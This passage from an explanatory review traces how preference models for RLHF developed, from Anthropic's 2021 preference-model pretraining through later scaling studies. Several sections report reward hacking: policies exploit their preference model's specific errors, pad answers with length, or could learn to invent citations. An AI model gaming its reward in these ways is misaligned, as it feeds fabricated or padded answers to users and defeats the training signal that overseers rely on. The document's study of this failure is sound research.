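PMP worked well only when the team added an imitation loss, so that the model also learned to reproduce the better text in each pair. Without it, PMP helped when there were few fine-tuning pairs but eventually did worse than no PMP. The team suspected that a model trained on preferences alone learns superficial cues, such as length, that don't carry over to other tasks. Cobbe and colleagues had likewise found that their verifier improved when it also learned to predict the text of solutions.

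To make the data binary, the team turned each ranked pair into two new pairs. If answer A was better than answer B, the new pairs were:

- "GOOD: A" is better than "BAD: A"
- "BAD: B" is better than "GOOD: B"

Each new pair contains the same answer twice, so the model learns which label fits that answer and never compares A with B directly. The labels still contain some information about rank. If answers of a certain kind win three quarters of their comparisons, "GOOD" is the right label for them three quarters of the time, and the loss is lowest when their score with "GOOD" exceeds their score with "BAD" by log 3, or about 1.1. But this training doesn't directly determine whether A should score higher than B when neither has a label.

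After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models with binary PMP were on average 5 percentage points more accurate than those with ranked PMP, and after 5,000 pairs they were 2 points more accurate. Results varied considerably between datasets. The binary PMP data also has twice as many pairs, so if the ranked models made a single pass through their data, as the binary ones did, they had half as much preference training, which could explain some of the difference.

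The result surprised some members of the team. They attributed it to the firm ordering that ranked PMP gives the model, which the model may have to unlearn if the final task ranks answers differently. A popular Reddit comment, for instance, may have little in common with a good summary. Binary PMP leaves a looser ordering, so the model has less to unlearn.

They tested this idea with 676 artificial symbols, one for every ordered pair of capital letters, which they placed in a random order. The final task was to learn this order from pairs of symbols. Before that, they pre-trained separate models on versions of the order scrambled by 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. They pre-trained another model on a binary task, with symbols from the top half of the correct order labeled "good" and the rest "bad".

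Models pre-trained on a more scrambled order needed more examples to learn the correct order, and heavy scrambling was worse than no pre-training. Binary pre-training did about as well as pre-training on the order with 40 swaps, which move at most 80 of the 676 symbols.

This supports the idea that learning the wrong order first can do harm. It is weaker evidence that binary data avoids the problem, because the binary labels came from the correct order, while the ranked models learned from scrambled ones. In PMP itself, the ranked and binary pairs both come from the same votes and edits, which may not match the final task. A fairer test would have derived binary labels from each scrambled order and compared them with ranked data from the same order.

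## What the result meant for training with human feedback

Askell and colleagues considered their result particularly important for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They expected reinforcement learning to improve "roughly in proportion with preference modeling capabilities", at least in the simple setting where the policy writes one answer and receives one score. They also expected reinforcement learning to beat imitation learning on some problems, especially ranked tasks.

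Askell et al. (2021) reasoned that recognizing good behavior and achieving it are closely related. Reinforcement learning makes answers that the preference model scores highly more likely, so a preference model that ranks answers more accurately should lead to a policy that produces better ones.

A preference model's accuracy may not predict how well it trains a policy, because accuracy is measured on a fixed set of pairs, while training moves the policy's answers toward whatever scores highest. Suppose a preference model ranks every pair correctly, except that it scores any answer with an invented citation above all others. If 1% of the test pairs include such an answer, the model is at least 99% accurate, but a policy trained on its scores could learn to invent a citation every time. Conversely, a preference model that often misranks answers of nearly equal quality will have low accuracy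 but may do the policy little harm.

### The first application

Anthropic applied the method to a general assistant four months later. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) called the 2021 paper "step zero" and itself "step one". It used the same seven model sizes and the same preference model setup, including PMP. Crowdworkers talked with the models and chose between two answers at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful answer, while others tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful one.

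Before reinforcement learning, the team used only context distillation, with no separate stage of imitating good answers. Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would after reading a long prompt of example conversations. The team regarded it as closer to prompting than to supervised training.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting policy's answers to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned that this may not represent performance on real tasks. Still, the result suggests that a policy trained on preferences can do better than the people who might have written examples for it to imitate, but Bai and colleagues did not train an imitation model on the writers' answers for comparison.

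OpenAI trained InstructGPT, also from 2022, differently. According to Bai and colleagues, OpenAI kept a supervised imitation stage before reinforcement learning, trained no preference model larger than 6 billion parameters, and mixed pre-training text into the reinforcement learning so that the policy would not lose other abilities. The two projects differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much the imitation stage contributed.

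### How much size added to accuracy

For the helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues found that accuracy roughly followed this formula, where P is the number of parameters in the preference model and D is the number of comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

They don't state the base of the logarithm. Elsewhere in the paper they give log(64) as about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm, so the first column of figures below is probably the right one:

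| Change | Gain with natural logs | Gain with base-10 logs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |
| Ten times as many comparisons | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |
| From 13 million to 52 billion parameters | 5.8 points | 2.5 points |

Whichever base the formula's logarithms use, making a preference model ten times larger improves accuracy about as much as training it on three times the data. With natural logarithms and 80,000 comparisons, the formula gives 65.7% accuracy for the smallest model and 71.5% for the largest, although the largest has 4,000 times as many parameters. Noisy labels may partly explain the small gain, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

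The formula has no counterpart for imitation learning, so it doesn't show whether preference modeling scales better. Bai and colleagues also trained preference models on the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, but found no smooth trend there. Behavior changed fairly sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, perhaps because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries. The lack of a smooth trend is a reason to be cautious about interpreting the slope of the 2021 curve for summaries.

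### Accuracy on a trained policy's answers

Size seems to have mattered more during reinforcement learning than these few points of accuracy suggest. To test this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half, using one to train the policy and the other to check its progress. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting mistakes specific to that model.

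The team trained small policies against a 52-billion-parameter preference model and against preference models of the policies' own size. The policies trained against the small preference models eventually scored poorly under a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Larger preference models were also better at telling stronger policies from weaker ones. These tests may understate the problem, because both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, so the two preference models could share mistakes.

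Crowdworkers' choices between successive versions of the policy also showed less improvement than the preference model predicted. Much of this gap arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the training prompts.

The final preference model was also less accurate on better answers. It ranked 74% of pairs correctly when the answers came from the original models, 70% when they came from best-of-k sampling, and 67% when they came from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Good answers are harder to tell apart, so some decline would occur even without exploitation. Still, accuracy measured on the original models' answers overstates accuracy on the answers that matter most in training.

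Bai and colleagues responded by collecting new comparisons on their latest policies and retraining both models about once a week. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred a policy trained with some of these newer comparisons to one trained only with the original ones.

Bai and colleagues also ranked pairs of answers by the trained policy's average log-probability, the score that Askell's team had used for imitation models. The policy ranked them less accurately than the preference model, even after being trained on that model's scores. Bai's team thought this might mean that their reinforcement learning could be improved.

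### The scaling claim at 15 million pairs

The largest later study of preference model scaling gives a mixed picture. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, using votes to decide which was better. They built on the PMP experiments in the 2021 paper, which they said had left the scaling of such training unexplored. They then measured the pairwise loss on three kinds of test:

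| Kind of test | Example | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spotting a factual error inserted into a good answer | Loss fell steadily at every model size |
| Objective | Picking the correct answer to a math or coding problem | Loss fell consistently only for the 72B model |
| Subjective | Predicting which chatbot answer a user preferred | Loss soon leveled off or rose at every model size |

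This fits poorly with the 2021 distinction, though the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. The objective tests resemble binary tasks, where preference modeling had shown no scaling advantage, and the subjective tests resemble ranked tasks, where it often had. But Wang and colleagues had no imitation baseline, so their curves show whether preference models improve, not whether they outperform imitation learning. Unlike Askell's team, they also trained on one website's votes and tested on other people's judgments.

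Style is part of the explanation. Early in training, the preference models relied heavily on length. Their accuracy was already 82% on Stack Exchange pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57% where the shorter answer had won. With more data, accuracy rose gradually on the pairs won by shorter answers and stayed about level on the others. A model that has stopped rewarding length will do worse on a test whose judges like long answers.

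When Wang and colleagues adjusted the subjective tests for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on human judgments but remained slightly behind on judgments by GPT-4. A larger model therefore helped on subjective preferences, but more training data still didn't. They left this as an open question, though they suspected that Stack Exchange votes conflict with some of what the other judges value.

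### From accuracy to a better policy

Testing the 2021 prediction requires varying the preference model and measuring the policies trained with it. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) did this with policies of 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. Its preference models learned from preference pairs for general chat and from right-or-wrong labels for math and code, where the researchers considered such labels more effective.

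Hou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter policy that had averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks. When the policy wrote four answers per prompt in training, its average rose to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter preference model and 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. With sixteen answers per prompt, the difference was smaller, with averages of 53.0 and 53.6. On AlignBench, a test of general chat in Chinese, the smaller preference model led to better results. The researchers suggested that the larger one had fitted noise in the human preferences.

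Training the policy also improved results much less than best-of-k sampling did with the same preference model. The comparison favors best-of-k, which gets many attempts at test time while the trained policy gets one. Still, it shows that a preference model can identify better answers than the policy trained with it learns to write.

Larger policies benefited less from the 32-billion-parameter preference model. The average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. Larger policies start from higher scores and have less room to improve, and their answers may also be harder for a fixed preference model to judge.

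In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA found a clearer benefit from size. They trained preference models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, then used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest preference model produced the best policy on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, after scores were adjusted for style. Accuracy on a math competition was also about 3% higher with the largest preference model than with the smallest, but code scores differed by less than 1%.

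The policy trained with the smallest preference model raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, and its ArenaHard score dropped substantially after the style adjustment. Answer length stayed much more stable with the largest preference model. The smallest model scored 92.0% and the largest 95.2% on RewardBench, a standard test of accuracy on fixed pairs, so the scores gave little indication of how differently the policies would behave.

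Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA concluded that a preference model with a low RewardBench score usually leads to a poor policy, but that the highest-scoring model doesn't reliably lead to the best one. They suspected that above 90%, scores do little to distinguish good preference models and resistance to exploitation matters more. This supports a weaker version of the 2021 prediction, that accuracy helps rule out bad preference models but doesn't determine how much the policy will improve.

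Size isn't a reliable guide across models with different training data either. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared published preference models on three benchmarks and found that larger ones often did worse. One with 8 billion parameters averaged 77.5%, while one with 340 billion averaged 77.1%.

### Why the returns diminish

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer a mathematical reason for diminishing returns from preference data. They treat the true quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so the policy can at best pick the best of those 2M. The best of 2M draws exceeds the average by no more than about σ√(2 log(2M)), which grows very slowly with M.

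A second limit is how far the policy moves from its starting point. Researchers measure this by KL divergence, K, which compares the probabilities that the two versions of the policy give to answers. Choosing the best of 64 answers, for example, corresponds to a divergence of about log(64), or 4.2. Together the two limits give:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 1, the limit set by the data rises only 11% when the number of comparisons grows from 10,000 to 100,000. Letting the policy move further than the data supports adds no benefit and risks the policy exploiting the preference model's errors. Bai and colleagues had seen the same square-root relationship in practice, with the preference model's score rising roughly in line with √K for much of training.

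Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. They trained preference models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the larger model. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. They used best-of-k and a reweighting of the policy's answers instead of reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't include the difficulties of that method. Human preferences may also be less regular than one model's scores.

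### Where preference pairs are still used

Preference models remain part of some recent training recipes. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models first learn by imitation, then go through RLHF with a preference model trained on 82,000 pairs, and finally train on tasks with checkable answers. The team removed math and competitive programming prompts from the RLHF stage because exact checkers give more reliable rewards for those problems. In early experiments, leaving the math prompts in lowered accuracy on a math competition by 2%.

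This division of labor resembles the split between ranked and binary tasks in Askell et al. (2021), but the NVIDIA paper justifies it by the reliability of the checkers, not by a comparison between preference modeling and imitation learning.

At Alibaba, Wang and colleagues started the preference models for the company's own RLHF from their Stack Exchange model, and reported gains of 4% to 8% on internal tests. The benefit was largest when they had few human judgments for fine-tuning, as with PMP in 2021. When the NVIDIA team tried the same starting point with its 82,000 pairs, it helped early in training, but a model started from an ordinary language model eventually caught up and scored slightly higher on RewardBench.

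The RM-R1 models also learn from preference pairs, but they write out their reasoning and then choose between two answers instead of giving each a single score. For chat, they first list criteria for a good answer, and for math or code, they first solve the problem. They learn partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for choosing the preferred answer and −1 otherwise. The best version, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5% on the three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best model that outputs a score directly.

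Pairwise comparison can also supply a reward without human preference data. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter policy write several stories for each prompt. A frozen copy of the original model compared every pair of stories on a criterion of good writing, and each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The researchers added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the total weight, which made it harder for the policy to exploit any single criterion.

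Human judges preferred the trained policy's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On one fiction benchmark, an AI judge preferred the trained policy to the original model in 73.9% of comparisons, and preferred a policy trained on absolute scores from a fixed list of criteria in 57.5%. The new method changed both the form of the reward and the order of the criteria, so we can't tell from this difference how much comparing pairs helped on its own.

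Preference pairs can also train a model when nobody has a good example for it to imitate. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask search questions that uncover evidence for a task. They tried eight questions at one step of a recorded search and preferred those that led to more of the necessary evidence. They first trained the model to imitate good questions, then trained it on pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

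When none of the eight questions was good enough, the model had nothing to imitate, but it could still learn from a pair that asking was better than stopping. On the benchmark with the longest chains of evidence, the trained model found 89.5% of what it needed, while the untrained model found 78.3% with the same number of questions. Imitation alone also improved results, so the pairs account for only part of that gain.
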